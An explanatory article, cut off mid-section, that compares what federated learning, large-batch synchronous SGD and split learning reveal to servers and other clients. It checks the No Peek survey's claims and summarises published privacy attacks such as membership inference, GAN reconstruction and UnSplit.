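# What federated learning, large-batch synchronous SGD and split learning reveal to the other party

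## How do the three methods train one model on data held by several parties?

Federated learning, large-batch synchronous SGD and split learning train a single neural network on data held by several parties, without any party sending its raw data to another. SGD, or stochastic gradient descent, is the standard procedure for training neural networks. Hospitals that may not share patient records can use these methods to build a joint diagnostic model, and phones can use them to improve a keyboard without uploading what their owners type. In each method, clients, which hold the private data, exchange messages with a server, which coordinates the training. The messages contain numbers computed from the data, and the server may be able to recover the data from them. *No Peek* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018), a survey from MIT, compares what each method reveals in a table and ranks split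 learning first. Judging that ranking requires knowing which numbers the clients and the server send each other.

### Layers, weights and gradients

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and puts the sums through a simple nonlinear function. One common function, ReLU, turns every negative number into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. A layer's outputs are called its activations, and they become the input of the next layer. The network's architecture specifies which layers it has, how large they are and how they connect.

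In the forward pass, an example runs through all the layers. A loss function then measures how far the output is from the label, the right answer for that example. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights. This requires the gradient, which is the direction and rate at which the loss changes with each weight, usually averaged over a batch of examples. Backpropagation computes the gradient from the last layer to the first with the chain rule. Each weight then moves a small step against its gradient. The learning rate sets the size of the step. Like the batch size, it is a training setting that people choose beforehand.

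A two-layer network with one weight per layer can show the arithmetic. The weights are 0.5 and 3, the input is 2 and the label is 1. The first layer gives 0.5 × 2 = 1, which ReLU leaves unchanged, and the second gives 3 × 1 = 3. The loss is half the squared error, ½ × (3 − 1)² = 2.

In the backward pass, the rate at which the loss changes with the output is 3 − 1 = 2. The rate for the second weight is 2 times the activation it multiplied, so 2 × 1 = 2. The rate for the activation is 2 × 3 = 6, and the rate for the first weight is 6 times the input, so 6 × 2 = 12. The gradient is therefore (12, 2). At a learning rate of 0.01, the weights become 0.38 and 2.98, the output falls to about 2.26 and the loss falls to about 0.80.

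Two features of this calculation also hold in networks with millions of weights. The input is a factor in the gradient of the first weight, so a gradient contains traces of the data. The first layer also needs only the number 6 from the second layer to finish the calculation, and split learning depends on this.

### Large-batch synchronous SGD

In *Revisiting Distributed Synchronous SGD* (2017), Chen, Pan and colleagues wanted to train large networks faster inside a data centre. They usually call the client a worker and the server a parameter server. There may be several parameter servers, each storing a share of the weights. One step runs as follows.

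1. Each of N + b workers reads the current weights from the parameter servers.
2. Each worker draws a batch of examples, computes the average gradient over that batch and sends it back, marked with the number of the step.
3. The parameter servers wait for the first N gradients of that step, average them and change the weights by the learning rate times the average.
4. They discard the gradients of the b slowest workers, and all workers read the new weights.

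The result is ordinary SGD on one large batch that combines the N workers' batches. The alternative at the time was asynchronous training, in which each worker sends its gradient when it is ready, without waiting for the others. By the time a gradient arrives, other workers may have changed the weights it was computed from. When Chen and colleagues simulated this delay on a network for reading handwritten digits, the test error rose from 0.36% to 0.47% at an average delay of 20 updates, and to 0.79% at 50.

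Waiting for slow workers delays each step, and the b spare workers limit that delay. In a run with 100 workers and no spares, the 98th gradient arrived within two seconds in about 80% of steps, but the last arrived that quickly in only 30%, and the longest wait was 310 seconds. From these timings, Chen and colleagues estimated that a pool of 100 machines trains fastest if the servers use the first 96 gradients and drop the other four. On an image classifier, their method finished 18 hours earlier than asynchronous training with 212 workers, but three hours later with 53.

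Large-batch synchronous SGD was designed for speed, without regard to privacy, and all its workers draw their examples from the same dataset. In *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019) explain that any machine in a data centre can read any part of the data, and the operator can shuffle it freely between machines, whereas in federated learning each client's data stays where it arose. The *No Peek* comparison therefore considers how large-batch synchronous SGD would perform if each worker held its own private examples. According to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025), ordinary data-parallel training of this kind also needs uniform hardware and constant fast connections, and it copes badly with failing machines.

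### Federated averaging

Federated learning has to work over phones' slow, intermittent connections. *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (McMahan, Moore and colleagues, 2017), the Google paper that introduced the method, assumed upload speeds of 1 MB per second or less and devices that take part only a few times a day, while charging and on unmetered wi-fi. The data were photos and typed text, including passwords. Because each phone holds little data and has a fairly fast processor, computation takes very little time and communication is the bottleneck. It therefore makes sense to do more computation on each phone so that training needs fewer rounds of communication.

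Their algorithm, federated averaging or FedAvg, makes that trade. At the start of a round, the server picks a random fraction C of the clients and sends them the current weights of the whole network. Each chosen client trains the network on its own data, making E passes over its examples in batches of size B and updating its copy of the weights after each batch. It then sends the new weights to the server, which averages the clients' weights, weighting client k's by n_k/n, where n_k is the number of examples that client holds and n is the total. The next round starts from this average.

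McMahan and colleagues tested whether averaging the weights of two networks gives a usable network. They used two digit classifiers, each trained on its own 600 images. When the classifiers started from different random weights, the averaged network was bad. When they started from the same random weights, the averaged network had a clearly lower loss on the full training set than either classifier. FedAvg meets this condition because all clients start each round from the weights the server has just sent.

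FedAvg can greatly reduce the number of messages. With the images shuffled evenly over the clients, a convolutional network for recognizing digits needed 626 rounds to reach 99% accuracy with one gradient per client per round, but only 20 with FedAvg at E = 5 and B = 10. When McMahan and colleagues sorted the images so that most clients had only two different digits, FedAvg with the same settings needed 229 rounds, compared with 483 for the single-gradient method. Three other FedAvg settings were slower than the single-gradient method. For a next-word predictor trained on posts by more than 500,000 authors, FedAvg reduced the number of rounds from 820 to 35.

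*Federated Learning in Practice* (Daly, Eichner and colleagues, 2024) reports that FedAvg and its variants are still among the most popular algorithms in practice, with production systems at Google, Apple and Meta. Avent and colleagues estimate that a typical deployment on phones uses 50 to 5,000 devices per round and runs for 500 to 10,000 rounds. They also describe a second setting, in which the clients are a few organisations, such as banks or hospitals. Medical records are the standard case. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) recommends the approach for patients whose records are scattered across many health systems.

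### One family of algorithms

Large-batch synchronous SGD and federated averaging look different, since in one the workers send gradients and in the other the clients send weights. They are nevertheless two settings of one algorithm. McMahan and colleagues needed a baseline for their experiments, took large-batch synchronous SGD from Chen and colleagues, and applied it to clients. They called the result FedSGD. In each round every chosen client computes the gradient g_k over all its local data and sends it, and the server changes the weights w with learning rate η:

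w_new = w − η · Σ (n_k/n) · g_k

The shares n_k/n add up to one, so the same line can take another form:

w_new = Σ (n_k/n) · (w − η · g_k)

The expression in brackets gives the weights that client k would reach by taking one step on its own. The result is therefore the same whether the clients send gradients and the server takes the step, or each client takes the step and the server averages the weights. The second version is FedAvg with one local pass (E = 1) over a single batch containing the client's whole dataset (B = ∞).

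Suppose a second client joins the small network example above, holding one example with input 1 and label 2. Its gradient at the weights (0.5, 3) is (−1.5, −0.25), and the average with the first client's gradient of (12, 2) is (5.25, 0.875). A server that applies this average gets the weights (0.4475, 2.99125). If the clients each take the step themselves, they get (0.38, 2.98) and (0.515, 3.0025), which also average to (0.4475, 2.99125).

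If each client takes two local steps before averaging, the result no longer matches FedSGD. The first weight becomes about 0.417, compared with about 0.407 after two rounds of FedSGD, because each client computes its second gradient at weights that only it has.

If a FedSGD client sends its new weights, the server can recover the client's gradient by subtracting them from the old weights and dividing by the learning rate. After many local steps, the same subtraction gives the weight update (the total change in the client's weights), which combines gradients computed at each step as the weights changed.

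The original methods still differ in some ways. Chen and colleagues average all gradients equally because their workers all use the same batch size, and each worker draws a fresh random batch at each step, whereas a FedSGD client uses all its data. The server still receives the same kind of object in both methods, and *No Peek* describes large-batch SGD as "very similar in essence to federated learning". *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) notes that FedAvg with one step per client and equal batches reduces to synchronous SGD. It also traces DiLoCo, a method for training large language models on clusters of machines far apart, back to FedAvg. The clusters exchange their changes only once every several steps, as phones do in FedAvg.

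### Split learning

Split learning differs from the other two methods because no client runs the whole network. *Distributed learning of deep neural network over multiple agents* (Gupta and Raskar, 2018) splits the network in two at a chosen layer, called the cut layer. The client keeps the layers up to and including the cut layer, and the server keeps the rest. Before training starts, the server sends the first client a description of the client's layers, and each side initializes its own layers with random weights. The client and server then exchange two messages in each training step.

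1. The client runs a batch of examples through its layers and sends the server the activations of the cut layer, one list of numbers for each example, together with the labels. Many papers call these activations "smashed data".
2. The server runs them through the remaining layers, computes the loss, and backpropagates as far as the cut. It updates its own weights and sends the client the gradient at the cut layer, that is, the rates at which the loss changes with the activations the client sent.

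With that gradient the client completes the backpropagation through its own layers and updates its weights.

Split learning cuts the small network between its two weights. The first client sends the activation 1 and the label 1 to the server. The server computes the output 3, changes its weight from 3 to 2.98 and returns 6. The client multiplies 6 by its input 2, gets 12, and changes its weight from 0.5 to 0.38. Both weights end up the same as when one machine did the whole computation. The client has disclosed the product of its input and its original weight, but neither number itself.

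When there are several clients, they take turns training. Before a client starts, it fetches the latest client-side weights, either directly from the client that trained last or as an encrypted file stored by the server or a third party. Gupta and Raskar prove by induction that the final network is the same as if one machine had trained on all the data, provided the starting weights and the order of the examples are the same. The method has no averaging step that could reduce accuracy. In their experiments on four image datasets, the accuracy of the split and ordinary networks differed by at most about 0.1 percentage points, for example 92.43% and 92.45% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small colour images.

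Taking turns is slow because the other clients sit idle while one trains. *SplitFed* (Thapa, Chamikara and colleagues, 2020) lets the clients work in parallel and adds a second server that averages the client-side weights, as in FedAvg. Sending labels to the server is also a drawback when they are sensitive, such as diagnoses. In the U-shaped variant, the client also keeps the last layers and computes the loss itself, so it need not send the labels. In the version that *ZORRO* (2025) describes, each client still passes its layers to the next one, both the first and the last.

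Gupta and Raskar had health care and finance in mind, fields where labelled data and computing power are both scarce, and planned for many data holders with a single supercomputer. They also wanted the supercomputer's owner to control the architecture and keep part of the weights, so that nobody else could run the finished model alone. *Split learning for health* (Vepakomma, Swedish and colleagues, 2018) applied the idea to small hospitals and remote screening centres. It reported that, with 100 clients training an image network on CIFAR-10, each client needed 0.15 teraflops (trillions of arithmetic operations) under split learning and 29.4 under either of the other methods, about 190 times as much.

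The savings in communication are less consistent. In the same paper's test of another network, ResNet, on the related CIFAR-100 images, split learning used 6 GB per client with 100 clients, compared with 3 GB for federated learning. With 500 clients, split learning used 1.2 GB per client and federated learning used 2.4 GB. Split learning's traffic grows with the amount of data each client holds, because clients send activations for every batch, while federated learning's traffic grows with the size of the model and the number of rounds.

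### Honest-but-curious and malicious servers

How much a server's operator can learn from any of these messages depends on what the operator is willing to do. An honest-but-curious server follows the protocol but stores what it receives and tries to infer private data from it. In practical terms, Daly and colleagues take this to mean an attacker who can see everything on the server but cannot deploy new code there. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks in Federated Learning* (2025) calls this the assumption behind most deployed federated systems.

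A malicious server departs from the protocol to learn more. In federated learning, it can send a client altered weights, chosen to make the client's reply reveal more than it otherwise would. *Attribute Inference Attacks for Federated Regression Tasks* (2024) studies such an attacker and mentions others that alter the architecture during training. In split learning, the server can steer the weights of the client's layers by returning a gradient at the cut layer that does not come from the agreed loss.

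In principle, clients can detect such tampering. *Practical Feasibility of Gradient Inversion Attacks* cites earlier work in which they could do so by inspecting the model or the gradients. A federated client has the whole model to inspect, but a split-learning client has no copy of the server's layers and must judge by the gradients the server returns.

The value of a defence also depends on this distinction. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic protocol that lets the server see only the sum of the clients' updates. Daly and colleagues state its guarantee for an honest-but-curious server. Clients can also be curious or malicious. A federated client sees the full network's weights in every round it joins, and a split-learning client receives the layers its predecessor just trained on private data.

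## Which artefacts does each method hand over, and to whom?

Hospitals often cannot send patient records to an outside company because regulations forbid it or the patients have not consented. Vepakomma and colleagues start from this problem in *No Peek*, and call a training method "no peek" if the server can train a model without directly observing the clients' raw data. This definition excludes only sending the raw data, so a client may send anything it has computed from its records, however much the result reveals about them.

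They also list what a method ought to protect:

- the input features
- the output labels
- the details of the model, including its architecture, parameters and loss function
- identifying information, such as which party contributed a particular record

Their table comparing the three methods is shorter than this list.

| Method | Data revealed | Hyperparameters revealed | Intermediate representation revealed |
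|---|---|---|---|
| Large-batch synchronous SGD | No | Yes | Yes |
| Federated learning | No | Yes | Yes |
| Split learning | No | No | Yes |

In the table, "hyperparameters" means the network's architecture and its learned weights. The word usually refers to training settings such as the learning rate and batch size, which the table leaves out. An intermediate representation is anything a party computes from the data during training and sends on, whether a gradient, a weight update or a layer's activations.

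### The case for split learning

Vepakomma and colleagues rank split learning first mainly because the server does not get the client's weights. In federated learning and large-batch SGD, the server and the clients all have the full architecture and weights, and the server also receives gradients or weight updates. They cite a 2017 attack by Hitaj, Ateniese and Perez-Cruz as evidence that an adversary with this access can approximately reconstruct the raw data. In split learning, the server receives the activations of a single layer but not the functions it would need to turn them back into data.

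The survey adds that deeper layers produce compact representations, which can keep the information a task requires and lose much of the rest. ReLU contributes to this loss because it turns every negative number into zero.

However, the ReLU argument applies only to the zeros, since ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged. In the small network described earlier, the server could have worked out the input from the activation if it had known the client's weight. Much of the case for split learning therefore depends on the client's weights staying secret.

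### Checking the table against the protocols

Vepakomma and colleagues write in the table's caption that split learning outperforms the other two methods on data, architecture, parameters and intermediate representations. The entries support this only for architecture and parameters, which share a column. All three methods have the same entry for data and the same entry for intermediate representations.

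The single "Yes" for intermediate representations also covers very different messages. One of McMahan and colleagues' digit classifiers has 199,210 weights and two hidden layers of 200 units each. A FedSGD client with 600 images sends one gradient per round, a list of 199,210 numbers, each averaged over the 600 images. If the same client used split learning with the cut after the first hidden layer, it would send 200 activations per image, or 120,000 numbers in one pass over its data, along with 600 labels. The gradient contains more numbers, but each set of 200 activations describes a single image.

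In their survey, Vepakomma and colleagues wrongly include activations among the things that clients and servers share in federated learning and large-batch SGD. The standard protocols don't send activations. In the survey's own algorithms, a federated client returns its weights or weight update, and an SGD worker returns a gradient marked with the step number. Both compute activations for every layer but keep them on their own machines.

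The other error concerns split learning. In the survey's description, each client trains the network up to the cut layer and sends "the weights to server", but in the accompanying algorithm the client sends activations. The difference matters because a server with the client's weights would have exactly what the ranking assumes it lacks. A similar confusion appears in a later survey, *Private and Secure Distributed Deep Learning* (Allaart, Amiri and colleagues, 2024), which defines distributed learning as training in which clients share details of their private models, such as gradients and weights, and includes split learning under this heading. Split-learning clients do share weights, but with one another rather than with the server.

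#### Labels and identities

Labels are on the survey's list of things to protect but have no column in its table. In Gupta and Raskar's original protocol, the client sends the labels with the activations. *No Peek* does not mention labels in its split-learning algorithm, although the server needs them to compute the loss. In federated learning and large-batch SGD, each client computes the loss itself and keeps its labels. A column for whether clients reveal their labels would therefore read "No" for these two methods and "Yes" for standard split learning.

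*USPLIT-VQA* (2026), which applies split learning to answering questions about images, describes the server's access to labels as a privacy violation. The U-shaped variant avoids sending labels to the server. In *Split learning for health*, Vepakomma and colleagues recommend it for highly sensitive labels such as a patient's disease status. In this variant, the client also backpropagates through the last layers and sends the resulting gradient to the server, as *LightSplit* (2026) explains. The server receives activations and gradients, but never the inputs, labels or final loss. This does not settle whether it can infer the labels from what it receives.

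The table also omits who contributed which record. Federated learning can hide this fairly well. McMahan and colleagues point out that the server does not need the source of an update, so clients could send updates through a trusted third party or an anonymizing network such as Tor. The server still needs the number of examples behind each update to weight the average.

In split learning, the server receives a separate list of activations for every example. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, it also records which client trained last, so it can link each list to a client. As future work, Gupta and Raskar suggest a chain of intermediaries modelled on Tor. Each intermediary would compute a few layers and pass the result on, which could keep the client's identity confidential.

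#### Whether the data stay local

For large-batch SGD, the "No" under "data revealed" is correct only if each worker holds its own private examples, as in FedSGD. In the algorithm that Chen and colleagues published and *No Peek* reprints, all workers draw from one shared dataset. *Collaborative Distributed Machine Learning* (Jin, Kannengiesser and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice, in which a central server gathers the training data and then distributes them so that every worker has a similar load. An operator who trains this way has already seen all the data.

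The server in Chen and colleagues' method also receives more gradients than it uses. It drops those of the slowest workers "when they arrive", so an honest-but-curious server can store and analyse them like the rest, even though they are not used to update the model.

### What the server and the other clients see

Judging these methods requires a table with more rows than the 2018 comparison and separate entries for the server and the other clients. In the two tables below, client-side weights are those up to the cut and server-side weights are those after it. Federated learning and large-batch SGD have no cut, so everyone has both sets. The entries assume the basic protocols, without secure aggregation or other added protections.

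This is what the server sees:

| Artefact | Large-batch synchronous SGD | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | None, if workers hold their own data | None | None |
| Labels | None, if workers hold their own data | None | All; none in the U-shaped variant |
| Architecture | Whole network | Whole network | Its own layers, and the client's if it designed them |
| Client-side weights | All | All | None |
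| Server-side weights | All | All | All |
| Gradients or weight updates | Every worker's gradient, including late ones | Every participating client's gradient or weight update | Gradients for its own layers and at the cut |
| Activations | None | None | Cut-layer activations for every example |
| Training settings | Learning rate | Learning rate, batch size, number of local passes, examples per client | Batch size; loss function, except in the U-shaped variant |

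And this is what another client sees:

| Artefact | Large-batch synchronous SGD | Federated learning | Split learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw inputs | None, if workers hold their own data | None | None |
| Labels | None, if workers hold their own data | None | None |
| Architecture | Whole network | Whole network | Client-side layers |
| Client-side weights | All, at every step | All, in each round it joins | All, when its turn comes |
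| Server-side weights | All, at every step | All, in each round it joins | None |
| Gradients or weight updates | Combined effect on the weights | Combined effect on the weights | Combined effect on the client-side weights |
| Activations | None | None | None, unless clients form a chain |
| Training settings | Batch size, loss function | Loss function, learning rate, batch size, number of local passes | Learning rate for the client-side layers |

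The entry for architecture under split learning conflicts with the "No" in the 2018 table. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the server sends the first client a description of the client's layers, so the server has the whole architecture even though it lacks some of the weights.

The combined change in the weights can reveal a single client's contribution if there are few clients. In the earlier example with two FedSGD clients, the weights moved from (0.5, 3) to (0.4475, 2.99125). A client that knows the learning rate, 0.01, can work out that the average gradient was (5.25, 0.875). The client with the gradient (12, 2) can then double the average and subtract its own gradient to get the other client's gradient, (−1.5, −0.25). With 100 equally weighted clients, the same method gives only the sum of the other 99 gradients.

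When split-learning clients take turns training, they can also work out each other's weight updates, but only for the client-side layers. If there are two clients, each can keep a copy of the weights it passes on and subtract it from the weights it receives at its next turn. The difference is the other client's update. With more clients, the two that train immediately before and after a third can compare their copies to isolate its update.

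Some variants of split learning do not pass weights between clients. Gawali, Arvind and colleagues (2020), in *Comparison of Privacy-Preserving Distributed Deep Learning Methods in Healthcare*, trained tuberculosis detectors this way on chest X-rays from five sources. Each client kept its own version of the first layers, so no other client saw them. The disadvantage is that training does not produce one complete network, so an X-ray has to go through the first layers of the client it came from. The algorithm printed in *No Peek* also gives each client separate weights and, unlike Gupta and Raskar's protocol, has no step for passing them on.

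In SplitFed, the variant in which clients train in parallel, the main server receives the activations and labels, and a second server receives and averages every client's client-side weights. Thapa and colleagues keep the two servers separate. If the servers shared their information, they would have the complete network and the activations of every example. Thapa and colleagues also consider encrypting the client-side weights so that the main server could average them without reading them.

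*Split learning for health* also describes a chain in which each client computes several layers and sends its activations to the next client, another data holder who may be a competitor. Only the last client sends activations to the server.

### How later surveys classify the same exposures

Later comparisons rate the protection of the model lower. In *Split Learning for Distributed Collaborative Training of Deep Learning Models*, Li, Yan and colleagues (2023) compare split learning with federated learning alone and with federated learning plus three sets of added protections. Differential privacy adds random noise to limit what the results reveal about any individual, secure multiparty computation lets parties compute a joint result without showing each other their inputs, and homomorphic encryption allows calculations on encrypted numbers. In their table, "Yes" means that a method protects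 the item, the reverse of its meaning in the 2018 table.

| Framework | Protects raw data | Protects model parameters | Protects model architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Federated learning | Yes | No | No |
| Federated learning with differential privacy | Yes | Variable | No |
| Federated learning with secure multiparty computation | Yes | No | No |
| Federated learning with secure multiparty computation and homomorphic encryption | Yes | Yes | No |
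| Split learning | Yes | Partial | Partial |

Li and colleagues explain in a footnote that "Partial" means that only the layers up to the cut are protected from the server. The share of the model this covers varies widely, even among their own experiments. Their network for predicting hospital discharges has layers of 2,808, 64, 32, 32 and 1 units, with the cut after the first set of weights. The client therefore holds 179,712 of the 182,816 connection weights, or 98%. In their image network, the client holds two small convolutional layers, with only about 3% of the convolution weights. The server holds the other three convolutional layers and all the fully connected ones.

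Split learning does not have the best rating in every column of this table either. Federated learning with both cryptographic protections gets a full "Yes" for model parameters, though Li and colleagues rate its computational efficiency as low and split learning's as high. Their table has no column for labels or intermediate representations, although the client sends both labels and activations in the standard protocol they describe. They examine the resulting privacy risk separately, in a numerical comparison. Thapa and colleagues' table has the same gap. It lists a privacy advantage for the model under split learning and SplitFed but not under federated learning, and it omits the labels that SplitFed clients send to the main server.

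Jin and colleagues consider federated learning unsuitable for financial institutions that want to train a risk model together without disclosing it to competitors, because each participant receives the model. Split learning seems suitable to them because it keeps at least parts of the model confidential. A hospital that cares more about protecting its patients' diagnoses than about keeping the model secret might choose differently, because standard split learning sends the labels, in this case the diagnoses, to the server.

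In *Oops!... They Stole it Again*, a survey of attacks on split learning, Khan and Michalas (2025) classify leaks by whether they affect the input features, the output labels, or the model's architecture and parameters, which is very close to the 2018 list. They treat each as a possible leak rather than as something the method either reveals or does not. An attacker may try to reconstruct a medical image from activations, or learn from a label that a patient has cancer. Khan and Michalas still write that split learning inherently offers better privacy because the client and the server cannot access each other's layers. That reason supports an advantage for the model's architecture and parameters, but it does not address input features or output labels.

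Some surveys include artefacts that the 2018 table omits. *SoK* (Supeksala, Ranbaduge and colleagues, 2025) identifies more than twenty kinds of information that parties exchange in distributed learning. One group includes gradients, weights and batch size, another includes layer outputs, and a third includes the points where a model is partitioned. Training settings and the position of the cut therefore count as information an attacker might use.

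*A Taxonomy of Attacks and Defenses in Split Learning* (Shabbir, Kanpak and colleagues, 2025) argues that exposing sensitive gradients or activations is a general weakness of collaborative learning, which fits the three "Yes" entries for intermediate representations in the 2018 table. *Fairis* (2026), a paper on defending collaborative training against manipulation, describes a trade-off in which split learning exposes fewer of the model's parameters to the server than federated learning does, but adds activations from which an attacker might recover the inputs. The 2018 table shows the reduction in exposed parameters in a separate column, but it doesn't show the added activations as a difference because all three methods have the same "Yes" for intermediate representations.

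## Does split learning keep the architecture and weights secret?

Vepakomma and colleagues rank split learning first mainly because they believe it keeps the network's architecture and weights secret. How much this helps depends on what an attacker could do with the full model, and on whether the server or another client can work out the parts it does not receive.

### What an attacker can do with the full model

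In federated learning and large-batch synchronous SGD, the server and every client hold the whole network. This gives them white-box access, meaning they can run any example through the network, read every activation and compute the example's gradient. An attacker with black-box access sees only the final output.

One use of white-box access is membership inference, finding out whether a particular record was in the training data. If a clinic trains a network on its HIV patients, learning that someone's record was in the training data reveals their diagnosis. *Comprehensive Privacy Analysis of Deep Learning* (Nasr, Shokri and Houmansadr, 2018) bases such an attack on the fact that SGD pushes the gradient for each training example towards zero, while the gradient for an unseen example tends to stay larger. An attacker who has the weights can compute the gradient for a particular record and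 feed it into a second network, which estimates whether the record was in the training data.

Nasr and colleagues tried this on a published image classifier with 82% accuracy on CIFAR-100. A black-box attack was right for 54.5% of records, barely better than the 50% expected from guessing. The white-box attack was right for 74.3%. The improvement came from the gradients, since using the inner activations alone was no better than using the output.

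They also tested the attack in federated learning:

| Attacker | Only observes | Also interferes with training |
|---|---|---|
| Another client | 72.2% | 76.7% |
| Server | 79.2% | 82.1%, or 87.3% if it isolates one client |

The client sees only the combined weights, but it can watch them change over many rounds as the other clients train on the same records. It can also interfere by altering its own update to raise the loss on the target records. If another client holds one of those records, that client's training abruptly lowers the loss again, which reveals that the record is in the training data.

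A split-learning server cannot run this attack directly, because it would need the client's layers to compute the gradient for a given record. Keeping those layers secret is therefore an advantage, as long as the server cannot obtain a good copy.

White-box access also makes the model easy to steal. *Model Extraction Attacks on Split Federated Learning* (Li, Rakin and colleagues, 2023) points out that a federated client can join without contributing useful data, download the latest model and keep it. The client can then search the copy for small changes to an input that cause errors, and use those changes to attack the original.

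### Attacks by one client on another

In the 2017 attack that *No Peek* cites, one federated client uses a generative adversarial network (GAN) to reconstruct what another client's data look like. A GAN consists of a generator, which produces artificial examples, and a discriminator, which evaluates them.

In *Unleashing the Tiger*, Pasquini, Ateniese and Bernaschi (2020) describe how a malicious client can reconstruct examples of a class that only another client holds. Suppose several clients train a face classifier, and only one of them has photographs of a certain person. The malicious client trains a generator on its own machine, using the shared classifier as the discriminator. It adjusts the generator until the classifier confidently identifies the generated images as that person. Between these adjustments, it submits generated images for training under a false label, which improves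 the reconstruction. The attack produces typical examples of the class, not necessarily copies of individual records.

Pasquini and colleagues showed that the attack also works in the U-shaped variant of split learning, where the client computes the loss. The attacker needs only gradients that have passed through the server's weights, not the weights themselves, and the server returns these gradients at every step. The server also updates its weights at every step, which would disrupt the generator's training, so the malicious client multiplies the gradient by a tiny number before sending it and divides the server's reply by the same number.

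In a U-shaped version of the small network used earlier, the client sends the server the gradient 2. The server changes its weight from 3 to 2.98 and returns 6. If the client first multiplies the gradient by 0.00001, it sends 0.00002, and the server's weight changes only to 2.9999998. The server returns 0.00006, and the client divides this by 0.00001 to get 6 again.

Pasquini and colleagues ran the attack with ten honest clients and one malicious client, on handwritten digits and photographs of faces. In both cases, the generator learned to produce examples of the target class. The server could look for unusually small gradients, but images the network already classifies confidently also produce small gradients. The variant that avoids sending labels to the server gives a malicious client more control, because in the standard protocol the server computes the loss and the client can't scale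 the gradient in this way.

### Who designs the client's layers?

Accounts of split learning differ on whether the server knows the architecture of the client's layers. In Gupta and Raskar's protocol, the server designs those layers. In Pasquini and colleagues' account, the clients agree on the architecture and the cut before training, and the server does not know what the client's layers look like.

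Some attacks fit a copy of the client's layers, so the attacker has to know what kind of layers to fit. Erdoğan, Küpçü and Çiçek (2022) assume in *UnSplit* that the server has this knowledge, which they consider realistic because the server's operator may be a researcher who designs a model for several health-care providers. Deng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Client-Cooperative Split Learning*, also assume that an attacker trying to reconstruct the data knows the architecture of the data owner's layers. In their system, all the clients first agree on the network's structure, then one supplies data and several others each train a segment.

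Clients who design their own layers avoid this exposure, but other attacks don't require the architecture. Shabbir and colleagues describe one in which the server trains a "pseudo-client", a substitute for the client's layers, without knowing their structure. Khan and Michalas list two such attacks, PCAT and FORA. FORA, introduced in *A Stealthy Wrongdoer* (2024), relies on the fact that activations reveal which features the client's layers respond to. The server trains a substitute to respond to similar features, then uses it to learn how to turn activations back into data. The substitute has to behave like the client's layers, but it does not need the same number or size of layers. Both PCAT and FORA do need auxiliary data, meaning public data that resemble the private data.

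### Who holds the client's weights?

Clients pass the client-side weights to one another, so any one client can expose the weights they all share by giving them to the server. Encryption does not prevent this, because each client must decrypt the weights to take its turn.

Li and colleagues, who recommend split learning for health care, acknowledge that such collusion would greatly weaken the protection of the other clients' data. Gupta and Raskar also accept that a server with the client's current weights could build a decoder for the activations. The server's operator may not need a dishonest hospital if it can register its own client, which would receive the weights in the normal way.

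The risk therefore grows with the number of clients. SplitFed also requires trusting a second server, which averages the clients' weights. In variants where each client keeps its own layers, a dishonest client can leak only its own weights, although these may help the server build a substitute for the other clients' layers.

### The argument from equivalent orderings

If no client reveals the weights, the server has to infer them. Gupta and Raskar argue that this is practically impossible if the client's part contains at least one fully connected layer, in which every output depends on every input. The N outputs of such a layer can be arranged in N! (1 × 2 × ... × N) orders without changing what the network computes, as long as the next layer's weights are reordered to match.

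One paper concludes that the server would have to try at least N! configurations for a layer with N units. For 4,096 units, N! has about 13,000 digits. At one configuration per second, the search would take longer than the current age of the universe.

The proof mistakenly uses the inequality N! > (N/2)^N, which is false from N = 6 onwards, since 6! is 720 and 3⁶ is 729. This doesn't affect the claim that N! grows at least exponentially. But the argument still fails, because the number of orderings doesn't measure how hard it is to find a working copy.

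All N! orderings compute the same function, so an attacker who wants a working copy can use any of them. If the fully connected layer is the cut layer, the server receives its outputs in a fixed order and doesn't need to work out the ordering.

An attacker also has no reason to try configurations one at a time, because gradient descent changes all the weights together. Ordinary training succeeds despite the same N! orderings. Gupta and Raskar themselves trained AlexNet, an image classifier with fully connected layers of 4,096 units, in 100 passes over the data.

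### Why activations alone do not determine the input

There is a better argument for secrecy. In ordinary training, both the inputs and the correct outputs are available. A split-learning server has the outputs of the client's layers but neither the inputs nor the weights, and many combinations of inputs and weights produce the same outputs.

Suppose that x is an input, written as a list of numbers, and W is the table of weights in the client's first layer, which computes Wx. Let A be any invertible transformation of the input, meaning one that another transformation, A⁻¹, can undo. Then

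(WA⁻¹)(Ax) = Wx

The weights WA⁻¹ and the input Ax give the same result as the true weights W and input x. In the small network, the client sends the activation 1, which could come from 0.5 × 2, 0.25 × 4 or countless other products. More examples do not remove the ambiguity, because the same A works for all of them. Adding client-side layers does not remove it either, since the added layers receive only Wx.

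This argument is valid, but it assumes that the attacker knows nothing about the inputs. Suppose the input is a patient's age and the server knows from published statistics that the average is 50. If the average activation is 25, the weight must be 0.5, and the server can convert every activation into an age.

Images contain much more structure of this kind. Neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, and most choices of A would turn a photograph into noise, so an attacker can rule them out. The architecture can exclude many more choices. A convolutional layer, the usual first layer for images, applies the same small filter at every position, and for most choices of A the alternative weights WA⁻¹ do not have this form.

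Activations from several training steps can reveal more than those from a single step. In the small network, the server returns 6 and the client's weight falls from 0.5 to 0.38. If the client then sends the same example again, the activation is 0.76 instead of 1. This fall of 0.24 equals the learning rate times 6 times the square of the input. A server that knows the learning rate is 0.01 can work out that the square is 4, so the input is 2 or −2. This calculation is much harder with large batches and many clients, because other examples also change the weights between the two messages.

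### How UnSplit copies the client's layers

*UnSplit* tests what an attacker can learn with little prior knowledge. The attacker is an honest-but-curious server, so the client cannot detect the attack. The server knows the architecture of the client's layers but not their weights, has no auxiliary data, and cannot choose inputs to send through those layers.

The attack starts with a randomly initialized copy of the client's layers and a guess at the input. It then repeats two steps:

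1. It keeps the copy's weights fixed and changes the guessed input, so that the copy's output comes closer to the activations the client sent.
2. It keeps the guessed input fixed and changes the copy's weights for the same purpose.

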